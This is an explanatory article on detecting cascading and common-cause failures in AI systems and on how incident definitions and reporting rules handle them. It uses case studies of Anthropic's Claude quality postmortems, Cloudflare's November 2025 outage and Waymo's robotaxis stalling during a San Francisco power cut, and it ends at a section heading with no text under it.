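# Detecting unexplained cascading failures in AI systems, and the limits of incident definitions

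## Incidents, cascades and case definitions

A cascading failure is a failure in one component of a system that causes failures in others. Engineers have studied such failures at length in power grids. In AI systems, the components are language models, the software that companies build on them, and the data that passes between them. These components often belong to different organisations, in which case each organisation sees only its own fault. Whether anyone has to report the whole chain of failures, or even look for it, depends on how a regulator or a database defines an "AI incident". Most of those definitions assume that somebody already knows an AI system did the harm.

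In a hypothetical week in June, a hospital's dictation software omits the last lines of some clinic letters. A clerk retypes them, and the IT desk logs a formatting fault. An insurer's claims assistant returns more claims than usual for missing information, and a manager logs a backlog. A pharmacy chain's ordering software delays some prescriptions by a day, and the pharmacy blames a slow connection. All three entries are minor, and the tickets are closed by Friday. One fault caused all three problems, but nobody has linked them. Linking means establishing that separately recorded events belong to one chain or share one cause.

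### What counts as an incident

A common starting point is *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), from the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy. Perset and Aranda wrote the definitions after reviewing more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. The paper defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial loss, and harm to health includes psychological harm.

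An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not. Hazards include near misses, which are events that almost caused harm. A serious AI incident involves more severe forms of the same harms as an incident: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define "serious".

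They also chose the words "series of events" to cover chains of events. The phrase covers harm that arises when two or more AI systems interact, including AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. It also covers small incidents that add up to a serious one. The OECD definition would therefore cover the invented week if a patient went without medicine and came to harm. But to apply it, someone first has to notice that the events at the hospital, the insurer and the pharmacy belong to the same series.

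The AI Incident Database, a public archive of press reports and documents about harm from AI, uses a different definition. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because near harm counts, an event that the OECD classifies as a hazard can enter this database as an incident. To qualify as near harm, the harm must have been prevented by something outside the system. A robot's dangerous movement therefore qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the abnormal movement itself and shuts down.

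This boundary makes it harder to spot a chain of failures early. A letter that nearly reached a pharmacist without its dosage might qualify, because the clerk who retyped the missing lines is an outside factor. But there would normally be no record if the dictation software had caught its own truncated output, even though a safeguard that suddenly fires every hour is a useful warning. Atherton and McGregor also presume that routine downtime and degraded performance stay out unless a source documents meaningful downstream effects. That is sensible for a public archive, which would otherwise fill up with complaints about slow chatbots, but the first signs of a cascade will often look exactly like the material its editors turn away. No other system is catching these signs either. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk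 industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Incidents are also hard to count. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the database and identified those that were hard to fit to its method. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear what day that incident began, whether it has ended for families whose children went into foster care, and whether it is one incident or one per family. Some harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual case reveals them. A continuing harm of this kind, with no single event to mark its start, is a standing condition. Sidhu and colleagues list when an incident begins and ends,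 and how to count repeats, among the questions still open.

The database does have terms for connections between events. A "variant" is a separate event with the same AI system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. "Related" incidents share something meaningful, such as an actor or a mechanism, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors against taking the label as proof of a common cause. The variant test requires knowing the system and the causes, and nobody knows these when a failure is unexplained. The OECD's news monitor avoids that problem by grouping events with similar summaries, but it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a story first connected two faults a month after they happened, the monitor would probably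 record it as a third event.

### Cascade, common cause or coincidence

The three log entries from the invented week fit three quite different histories.

In the first, the hospital's software cuts off the last lines of the letters, which happen to hold the diagnosis codes. The insurer's assistant reads the letters, finds no codes and returns the claims. The pharmacy's software waits for the insurer's approval and holds the prescriptions. This is a cascade because each failure triggers the next, and repairing the hospital's software stops them all.

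In the second history, the three organisations exchange nothing. All three products run on the same hosted language model, and the supplier has reduced the maximum length of the model's answers. The letters lose their endings, the claims assistant drops fields from its forms, and the ordering software receives incomplete instructions and tries again. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail because they share a fault and none triggers another. Repairing the hospital's software would therefore not help the pharmacy.

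The faults may also have been a coincidence. In that case, the hospital had a bad template, the insurer had introduced a new form, the pharmacy really did have a slow line, and each problem needs its own repair. Thousands of organisations log minor faults every week, and some will coincide by chance, so a shared date on its own is weak evidence of a connection. The order of the faults is slightly better evidence. In a cascade, faults should appear in the order in which the systems depend on each other, whereas a shared fault can surface everywhere at about the same time. But the order can also mislead, because the organisation that notices first may not have failed first.

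Real failures can also combine the types, as when a shared fault affects two places and a cascade spreads from one of them. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, describe an AI system as a stack of eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom, through models and data, to agents at the top. Failures can spread within a layer, as when one agent's error passes to the agents that depend on it, or between layers. They expect failures to be more likely to spread upward, since the upper layers depend on the lower ones. When separate teams monitor separate layers, they miss anomalies that show only faintly in several of them. Xing and Lin base this argument on how such systems fit together rather than on measured failures, but the problem is the same as in the example of the hospital, the insurer and the pharmacy, except that it occurs within a single company.

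Agents make both kinds of failure harder to handle. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that a failure can cascade between agents faster than a person can step in. They also note that when an operator starts many agents from a single specification, the copies share any flaw in it and fail together. This has no real counterpart in a workforce of people who think independently. Finding the fault afterwards may mean reconstructing the chain from logs, and some outcomes have no single point of failure because they come from the interaction between the agents.

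Here, a failure is "unexplained" if its effects are visible but their cause, or the connection between them, is not. The term does not imply that the failure could never be explained. The hospital, the insurer and the pharmacy each closed their tickets because they had an explanation that satisfied them, but the connection between the effects remains unexplained.

### Defining cases before anyone knows the cause

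Public health has long used case definitions, which are written criteria for deciding whether an event counts as an instance of a given problem. A shared definition lets people in different places count the same thing, even before anyone knows what it is.

In August 2019 health officials across the United States were seeing e-cigarette users with serious lung injuries. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shared a case definition with the states late that month. The ASCO Post's *Lung Disease Associated With E-Cigarette Use* gave the first national count under that definition, which was 380 confirmed and probable cases from 36 states and the US Virgin Islands by 11 September. Before the CDC shared its definition, states could report patients, but nobody could add up the reports and know that every state was counting the same kind of case.

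A later version, CDC's *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Primary Case Definitions* (2019), carries the date 18 September. A confirmed case had to meet four conditions:

- The patient had vaped, or had inhaled a heated concentrate ("dabbing"), in the 90 days before symptoms began.
- A chest X-ray or CT scan showed abnormal patches in the lungs.
- Tests found no infection. The minimum was a negative panel for respiratory viruses, plus a negative influenza test where influenza was circulating.
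- The medical record contained no other plausible diagnosis, such as heart disease or cancer.

A probable case met the same conditions except the third. Either tests had found an infection or nobody had run the minimum tests, but the patient's doctors believed that infection alone did not explain the injury.

None of these conditions specifies a chemical as the cause. The list of inhaled substances seems deliberately wide: nicotine, marijuana, THC (the main psychoactive compound in cannabis), CBD, synthetic cannabinoids and flavourings. In October CDC still could not name the chemical responsible, or say whether there was only one, but *Severe Pulmonary Disease Associated with Electronic-Cigarette–Product Use* (Schier, Meiman and colleagues, 2019) had provided interim guidance on 6 September. Officials could count patients and give advice before they knew the cause. They attached a note saying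 that the definition would change as they learned more, and they restricted it to surveillance, so doctors were not supposed to use it to diagnose or treat patients.

However, the exposure condition rested on the assumption that the contaminant reached people only through vaping. Every person counted had vaped because the definition required it, so the perfect association between vaping and injury in the case list could not show whether the assumption was correct. If the same contaminant had reached some people by another route, the count would have left them out. To test the assumption, officials would have had to look at people who did not meet the definition.

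Incident definitions for AI require more knowledge of the cause. Under the OECD's wording, an AI system must have led to the harm. Atherton and McGregor ask editors whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Both tests therefore work best once an investigation is over. A public health style definition for the invented week could be: since 1 June, a document tool that uses any hosted language model has produced output with missing text or fields, and no local change or known outage explains it. The hospital's IT desk and the insurer could both apply that definition on the Wednesday. The pharmacy's delayed prescriptions would not meet it, so it is an open question how wide the definition should be.

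### Sensitivity and precision

Sensitivity and precision measure how well a case definition works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the definition identifies. Precision is the share of flagged events that are true cases. Widening a definition usually raises sensitivity and lowers precision.

The figures in this table are invented. Suppose a group of organisations logs 1,000 events in a month, and 10 of those events belong to one chain.

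| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Events flagged | 5 | 159 |
| Chain events among them | 3 | 9 |
| Chain events missed | 7 | 1 |
| False alarms | 2 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| Precision | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% | 9 ÷ 159 = about 6% |

The broad definition has very low precision because the chain is rare, even though analysts using it rightly exclude 840 of the 990 unrelated events, or 85%. When only one event in a hundred matters, even a modest error rate on the other ninety-nine produces more false positives than there are true cases. A proportion of one in a hundred is plausible. The OECD says its monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keeps around 10 as incidents or hazards, though the same page elsewhere puts the daily yield at 30.

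If each flagged event takes an hour to check (also an invented figure), one analyst needs most of a working day under the narrow definition and about a month under the broad one. Sidhu and colleagues expect sensitivity and the burden of alerts to become harder to balance as AI systems grow. Whether a month is too long depends on what happens in the chain in the meantime.

Sensitivity matters more for linking events than the table suggests, because analysts must find at least two events to see a connection. Suppose a chain has left one event at each of three organisations. If analysts find each event with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, they find two or more about 22% of the time. At 90% the figure is 97%, so tripling the sensitivity makes the link more than four times as likely. The assumption of independence is generous, because a definition built around missing text will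 tend to miss all the events that show up as delays.

Nobody can calculate sensitivity while a chain is still unexplained, because the 10 in the denominator is known only afterwards. Analysts can still measure precision, since that requires checking only what they flagged and not what they missed. In an analysis of cloud services for generative AI cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, which gives a rough idea of how much automated monitoring misses. The true share may be larger, because incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed are not in the data.

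CDC's two grades of case were one way to ease the trade-off. Officials could use the strict grade when they wanted to be sure they were studying the right illness, and both grades together when they wanted to know how far it had spread. Of the 2,668 hospitalised patients in the national count by January 2020, 1,267 were only probable cases, so a count using the strict grade alone would have been little more than half as large.

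### From a definition to a duty to report

A case definition does not require anyone to report incidents. The OECD followed its definitions with a standard reporting form, published in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. It is designed to complement national reporting rules rather than replace them, so the duty to report has to come from elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes the dimensions of a reporting system, including who submits and who receives reports, what type of incident they cover, how far the risk must have materialised and how the rule is enforced.

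The condition that starts a duty to report, together with its deadline, is the reporting trigger. It takes a definition and adds three choices.

One question is who must report. In the common-cause version of the invented week, the model's supplier knew it had changed the length limit but could not see any patients, while the hospital could see its patients but did not know about the change. Sidhu and colleagues argue more generally that no single actor can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers. If only the supplier had to report, the harm would be missed, and if only the hospital had to, the cause would be. If everyone had to report, one fault would produce several reports, and somebody would have to combine them.

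Rules also differ in what the reporter must know before reporting. A rule can require a report when someone suspects harm, when harm is certain, or when it is certain that an AI system caused it. The last standard is the easiest to defend against complaints about false alarms, but it is nearly useless for an unexplained cascade because the duty to report begins only after someone has established the cause. It may also give organisations a reason not to investigate thoroughly. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on outbreaks that may cross borders, instead let an event of unknown cause qualify.

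The remaining choice is when the deadline starts. Suppose the fault began on Monday 1 June, the hospital noticed the problem with its letters on 3 June, and the supplier found the shared cause on 24 June. A 15-day period, one of several in EU and Californian law, would end on 16 June if it ran from the start of the fault, on 18 June if it ran from the hospital's discovery, and on 9 July if it ran from the day someone established the link. Reports due on the earlier dates would contain less information. By 18 June the hospital could have reported only that some letters were missing their last lines and that a clerk had fixed them. That report would be useful only if the same office had also heard from the insurer and the pharmacy, and if its rules let it treat three trivial events as one.

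## Two service failures in 2025 whose symptoms misled investigators

The organisations in the invented week had little chance of linking their faults, because each held only its own records. In 2025 two companies had similar trouble even though they held nearly all of the relevant records. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, gave some users degraded answers for about a month before finding that three separate faults were responsible. Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a single fault on 18 November that its staff first mistook for an attack.

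### Three faults in Claude's answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to the infrastructure that runs the models rather than to the models themselves. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own programming interface and two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments, so a change can break Claude on one kind but not the others.

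The earliest fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up separate servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests went to those servers and got worse answers. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

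The next fault corrupted the output. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, and these servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. The answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

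The remaining fault lay in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable could then give different results, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had resolved the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in the fast approximate method the code used to find the most probable tokens. This method, called approximate top-k, returned completely wrong results for some models and batch sizes.

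| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September; rollout to all platforms finished on 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler error | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

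The postmortem gives two dates for the start of the compiler error. Anthropic could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

### Why the faults looked like ordinary complaints

Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these reports from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Some scepticism was reasonable, because complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The first complaints may not have come from the routing error, since some users are unhappy in any week.

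Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases each change to a small group first. These steps did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches an acceptable answer.

A benchmark could have registered very little in the early weeks, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of the questions and a misrouted request passes only 50%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.24 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about 1.3 points, and engineers would need more than 100,000 questions for a 0.24-point drop to stand out clearly. With 16% misrouted, the score falls by 4.8 points, which a 1,000-question benchmark would show, but only if its questions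 passed through the same load balancer as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier evaluations were routed differently.

The complaints also seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others got none. If 0.8% of requests had been misrouted independently, a user who sent 100 of them would have had a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one bad answer, and hardly anyone would have gotten many. The problem could also reasonably be called either widespread or small, depending on whether one counted users or requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the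 period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, but even the worst hour affected only 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

From 25 August the other two faults caused further symptoms, on other models and at other rates. The compiler error was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed with unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

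Reading many bad answers would have been the quickest way to find such a bug, but Anthropic's privacy controls limit when its engineers can see conversations, particularly ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore depended heavily on users who reported problems. The controls protect people who discuss private matters with Claude, and the postmortem does not suggest loosening them. Anthropic has promised tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy.

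On 29 August Anthropic posted a status notice, preserved in *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a page on the outage-tracking site IsDown. In it the company acknowledged that Opus 4.1 had given degraded answers from 25 to 28 August, and blamed an update to the software that runs the model. The model and dates match the corrupted output, so the explanation was plausible, but it covered only one of the three faults. Anthropic had marked the incident as resolved by the next day. The load-balancing change also took place on 29 August, and complaints spiked. Anthropic concedes that it did not immediately connect the spike with what looked like a standard change.

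The status notices in *Model output quality* (2025) show that Anthropic diagnosed the faults in stages. On 9 September the company described two separate faults, both resolved. On 12 September it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3, and ten minutes later it announced that it had identified the root causes. The full diagnosis therefore took 38 days from 5 August. Anthropic had fixed the routing error after 30 days, so its engineers must have understood that fault by then. The corrupted output and the compiler error each took about eight or nine days from their start to the main fix, but Opus 3 took longer.

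Only Anthropic could have made the connection much sooner, because only Anthropic had both the complaints and the record of its own changes, but it had no clear way to match them. Amazon and Google saw very little, because misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two faults didn't affect those platforms. In hindsight, this contrast was a clue, because if a model gives worse answers through one supplier than through another, the fault is more likely to be in the servers than in the model. A customer with accounts at both suppliers could have run the same prompts through each, although at a rate of 0.8% they would have needed a great many prompts to see a difference.

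### How one database change stopped Cloudflare's traffic

Cloudflare's outage was much easier to notice. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many websites behind its network got an error page. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify, Uber and Zoom among the services that went down.

The fault began in the supply line of a machine-learning model. The model gives each request a score that indicates whether a bot or a person sent it, and Cloudflare's customers use the scores to decide which visitors to block. The model works from a "feature file", a list of the traits (features) that it examines in a request. Because bots change their behaviour quickly, Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) set out the sequence on the day of the outage, with all times in UTC:

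1. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on a database. Users of the database already had indirect access to some underlying tables, and the change let them see the descriptions of those tables as well.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying which database it meant. Where the new permissions applied, the query now found the table in two places and returned duplicate rows.
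3. Each duplicate became an extra feature in the file. The model normally used about 60 features, and the faulty file held more than 200.
4. The software that handles traffic on Cloudflare's machines reserves memory for at most 200 features. When it loaded the larger file, it hit that limit, produced an error that the code did not handle, and crashed.
5. Other Cloudflare products relied on the same traffic-handling software and failed with it. These included Workers KV, a data store, and Access, which controls who may log in to customers' internal systems.

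This outage was a cascade in the strict sense, since each failure triggered the next and restoring the feature file stopped nearly all of them. It also crossed company boundaries, because ChatGPT and Claude were healthy services behind another company's failing network.

The investigators were confused because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was gradually introducing the new permissions across the database, and a query produced a bad file only if it ran on a part that had been updated. Every five minutes the network could receive a good file or a bad one, so traffic repeatedly failed and recovered. Recoveries like this also make it hard to test a fix. If half of the database has the new permissions, the next file has an even chance of being good whatever anyone does, so an engineer who has just tried a fix may wrongly conclude that it worked. The fluctuation ended only when every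 part of the database was producing bad files and the network stayed down.

Internal errors do not usually come and go in this way, so Cloudflare's staff suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. A network of hijacked devices called Aisuru had recently launched several very large attacks of this kind. Then Cloudflare's public status page also went down. The page runs entirely outside Cloudflare's network, so a fault inside the network should not have affected it, and some staff concluded that an attacker might be targeting both. The status page's failure turned out to be a coincidence.

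The company's own engineers were also misled. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and for the next hour and a half the team concentrated on Workers KV, which seemed to be the source but was failing because of the crash. At 13:05 engineers let Workers KV and Access bypass the newest traffic-handling software, which reduced the damage but did not fix the fault. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and installed an older, working one. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

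Finding the correct cause therefore took a little over two hours from the first symptom. Cloudflare puts the start of the failures at 11:20 in its summary and at 11:28 in its timeline, so the interval was either 2 hours 17 minutes or 2 hours 9 minutes. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors the internet from outside, saw failures from about 11:30. The errors it recorded pointed to servers that failed while processing requests, not to broken network connections. That is weak evidence against a flood of traffic, because an overloaded server can return the same errors. The people responsible for the database were probably best placed to find the cause sooner, because they had changed its permissions less than half an hour before the first errors.

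### Too few causes and too many connections

The two investigations went wrong in opposite ways. At Anthropic, several faults produced what looked like one vague decline, so investigators had to keep searching after they found a cause for part of it. Cloudflare had one fault, which its staff connected to an unrelated failure of the status page. More effort to link events would have helped Anthropic but could have made things worse at Cloudflare, where two failures at about the same time looked like strong evidence of a single attacker.

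Cloudflare's engineers knew within minutes that something was wrong and took two hours to identify the problem, while Anthropic needed several weeks to be sure there was one. Much of this difference comes from the kind of failure. Software can count error pages automatically, but a bad answer from a language model still arrives as a completed request, so a monitor that checks only whether requests succeed will record nothing unusual.

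In both cases the timing of changes was useful evidence. Anthropic saw complaints spike on the day of the load-balancing change, and Cloudflare's errors came and went as it replaced a file every five minutes. Plotting the symptoms against those changes might have revealed the cause earlier, and researchers have worked on automating such comparisons. But a large company makes many changes in a day, and the relevant one is easier to pick out afterwards.

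### The postmortems of 2026

Anthropic's detection problem came back. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again traces a decline to three separate changes, this time in Claude Code and two related products:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before it answered, in order to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
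- On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at coding. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users on a different schedule, and together they again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company began to investigate in early March but could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's everyday use reproduced the faults. The bug of 26 March took more than a week to find. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to detect, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when engineers tested the public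 version. The bug probably also explained separate complaints from some users that they were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected.

Some of the three changes were harder to detect than others. Anthropic's tests had already shown that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable, and the company accepted this in exchange for speed. The instruction to keep answers short is more worrying because it passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set during the investigation. The company had promised more sensitive evaluations after the faults of 2025. But those faults were in the servers, while the 2026 faults were in the products built on top of them, so a better check on the servers might well have missed them.

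Cloudflare's 2026 incident reports show less of the confusion seen in 2025. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes the closest comparison. A clean-up task was supposed to request the internet addresses that customers wanted to remove, but it left a value blank, so the system returned every address that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the task began deleting them all. The damage started at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare's engineers became involved at 18:13, after failures on one of the company's own websites, and one of them found the task and stopped it at 18:46.

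The diagnosis took 50 minutes, and Tuber and Trumic do not mention any suspicion of an attack. The symptom was simpler, because addresses disappeared steadily and did not come back by themselves. The task still ran for 17 minutes before the engineers were called in, and Cloudflare has promised monitoring that will detect when a change removes addresses too quickly or too widely. The repair took longest, lasting until 23:03.

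A month earlier, an automated configuration error had drawn other organisations' traffic through Cloudflare's data centre in Miami. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) reports that this lasted 25 minutes, which leaves little room for a long misdiagnosis. *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's report on its repair programme, claims that the finished work would have prevented the November outage. That claim concerns stopping faults before they spread and does not address how quickly staff would recognise the next fault with misleading symptoms.

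### Whether either event was an AI incident

The OECD definition of an AI incident requires that an AI system led to harm. Anthropic's case clearly involved a malfunction of an AI system, since the software that picked the wrong words is part of one on any reading. The harm is less clear, because the postmortem documents bad answers but no injury or financial loss. One developer losing paid working hours to corrupted code would make the event an incident, and this probably happened, given how many Claude Code users were affected. Without a documented loss, however, hazard is the safer classification. The AI Incident Database would probably exclude the event, given its presumption against degraded performance.

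Whether Cloudflare's outage counts as an AI incident depends on what the AI system includes. The bot-scoring model was sound, but its input file was faulty, and the software around it crashed before the model could score anything. One could argue that the model forms a single system with the feature file it needs and the software that loads it. In that case, an AI system malfunctioned, and the outage was an incident if someone suffered harm. The outage could also be seen as an ordinary software failure, since any program with a fixed memory limit can crash when it loads an oversized file. Cloudflare's planned repairs, such as checking its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, are standard software engineering.

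Atherton and McGregor's test is whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. For the Cloudflare outage, the result depends on whether "without the AI system" means removing the system or replacing it. With no bot-scoring model, Cloudflare would have had no feature file and no crash that day, but a conventional filter that read a list of rules of the same size could have caused an identical outage.

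A less visible effect of the same fault fits the definition better, because an AI system's output was wrong and people lost access to services as a result. Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the traffic-handling software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who had chosen to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of genuine visitors. The most defensible reading is that this blocking was a minor AI incident, while the crash was a software failure that happened to start in the data supply for an AI system. Neither comes close to a serious incident under the OECD's wording, which requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be irreversible as well as serious, since Cloudflare restored its services the same day.

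The classification would have come too late to help the investigators in any case. At noon on 18 November, Cloudflare's staff would have recorded a suspected attack, and in mid-August Anthropic had complaints that it could not distinguish from the usual ones. A definition based on symptoms could have covered Anthropic's case early, for example "users report worse answers from a hosted model, and no known outage explains it". But people constantly make that complaint about language models, so most reports matching this definition would have been false alarms.

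## Stalled robotaxis and a reporting rule built for crashes

On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in junctions across San Francisco during a power cut, with their hazard lights flashing. A stalled car is much easier to notice than a slightly worse answer from a chatbot, and videos of the robotaxis soon spread on social media. But the main federal reporting rule for automated vehicles covers only crashes, so it doesn't cover cars that simply stop in the road.

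### From a substation fire to a blocked fire truck

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service with no driver in the car. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts its Bay Area fleet at more than 800 vehicles. The failure spread in six steps:

1. On Saturday afternoon a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 130,000 customers.
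2. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city.
3. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a car asks Waymo's remote staff to confirm its choice before it moves.
4. Many cars asked at about the same time, and a backlog of requests built up.
5. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion on streets that were already jammed.
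6. Some stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of them was keeping a fire truck from an active fire on Grant Avenue.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, gives the explanation involving remote staff. A San Francisco Chronicle report made the mayor's messages public in January, and Mass Transit carried it as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

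Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars freezing mid-ride, and Jacobs wrote of groups of cars that would not proceed without a working signal. Waymo replied that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Both accounts can be true, because that figure covers only successful crossings. Waymo gave no figure for the requests, the delays or the cars that got stuck, and its post does not mention the fire truck. The company blamed the gridlock mainly on the power cut. It has an obvious interest in that explanation, but police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, so human drivers were struggling too.

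At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling the Chronicle that its cars were in service and that it was monitoring the situation. It paused the service at 6 p.m., 14 minutes after the mayor's message about the fire truck. Lurie sent five messages in three hours, listing blocked places from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset, across the city. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana answered that all of those locations had been clear since before 7 p.m., but that her staff had not passed this on. Waymo resumed service the next day.

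The connection between the stops was partly obvious from the start because everyone could see the dark traffic lights, but outsiders could not see the queue of requests. City officials learned of blocked streets one at a time, whereas Waymo could have seen the whole problem from the length of the queue. Only Waymo could have recognised a fleet-wide failure before the streets filled up.

### Why caution failed across the fleet

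For a single car, requesting help from remote staff when the right move is unclear is a good policy, because a wrong decision at a dark junction can cause a serious collision and a request normally takes little time. But the wait depends on how many other cars are also requesting help.

Suppose the remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 100 (these figures are invented). A small power cut raises requests to 500 an hour, the staff keep up, and nobody outside the company notices. A larger one raises them to 720, so the queue grows by 120 requests every hour. A car that asks for help after one hour waits 12 minutes, and one that asks after two hours waits 24. (The real queue would eventually grow more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests.) A policy can therefore work well in every small outage and fail badly in a slightly larger one. This fits Waymo's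 explanation that it had introduced the checks early on, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

The harm existed only at the level of the fleet. An engineer who read one car's log would find that it had stopped at a dark signal, asked for confirmation and waited for the answer, as Waymo intended. A test with one car would also have gone well, because the staff would have replied promptly. Human drivers make mistakes at dark traffic lights too, but they don't all wait for confirmation from the same office. The dark signals were a common cause of the requests, and the backlog of requests then started a cascade through the city's traffic.

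Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the checks, and if the cars cross too readily, the result will be collisions. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called instead for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure, in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the same article that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. His request is harder to meet, since an earthquake could damage the communication links that remote staff depend on.

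### What the federal order requires

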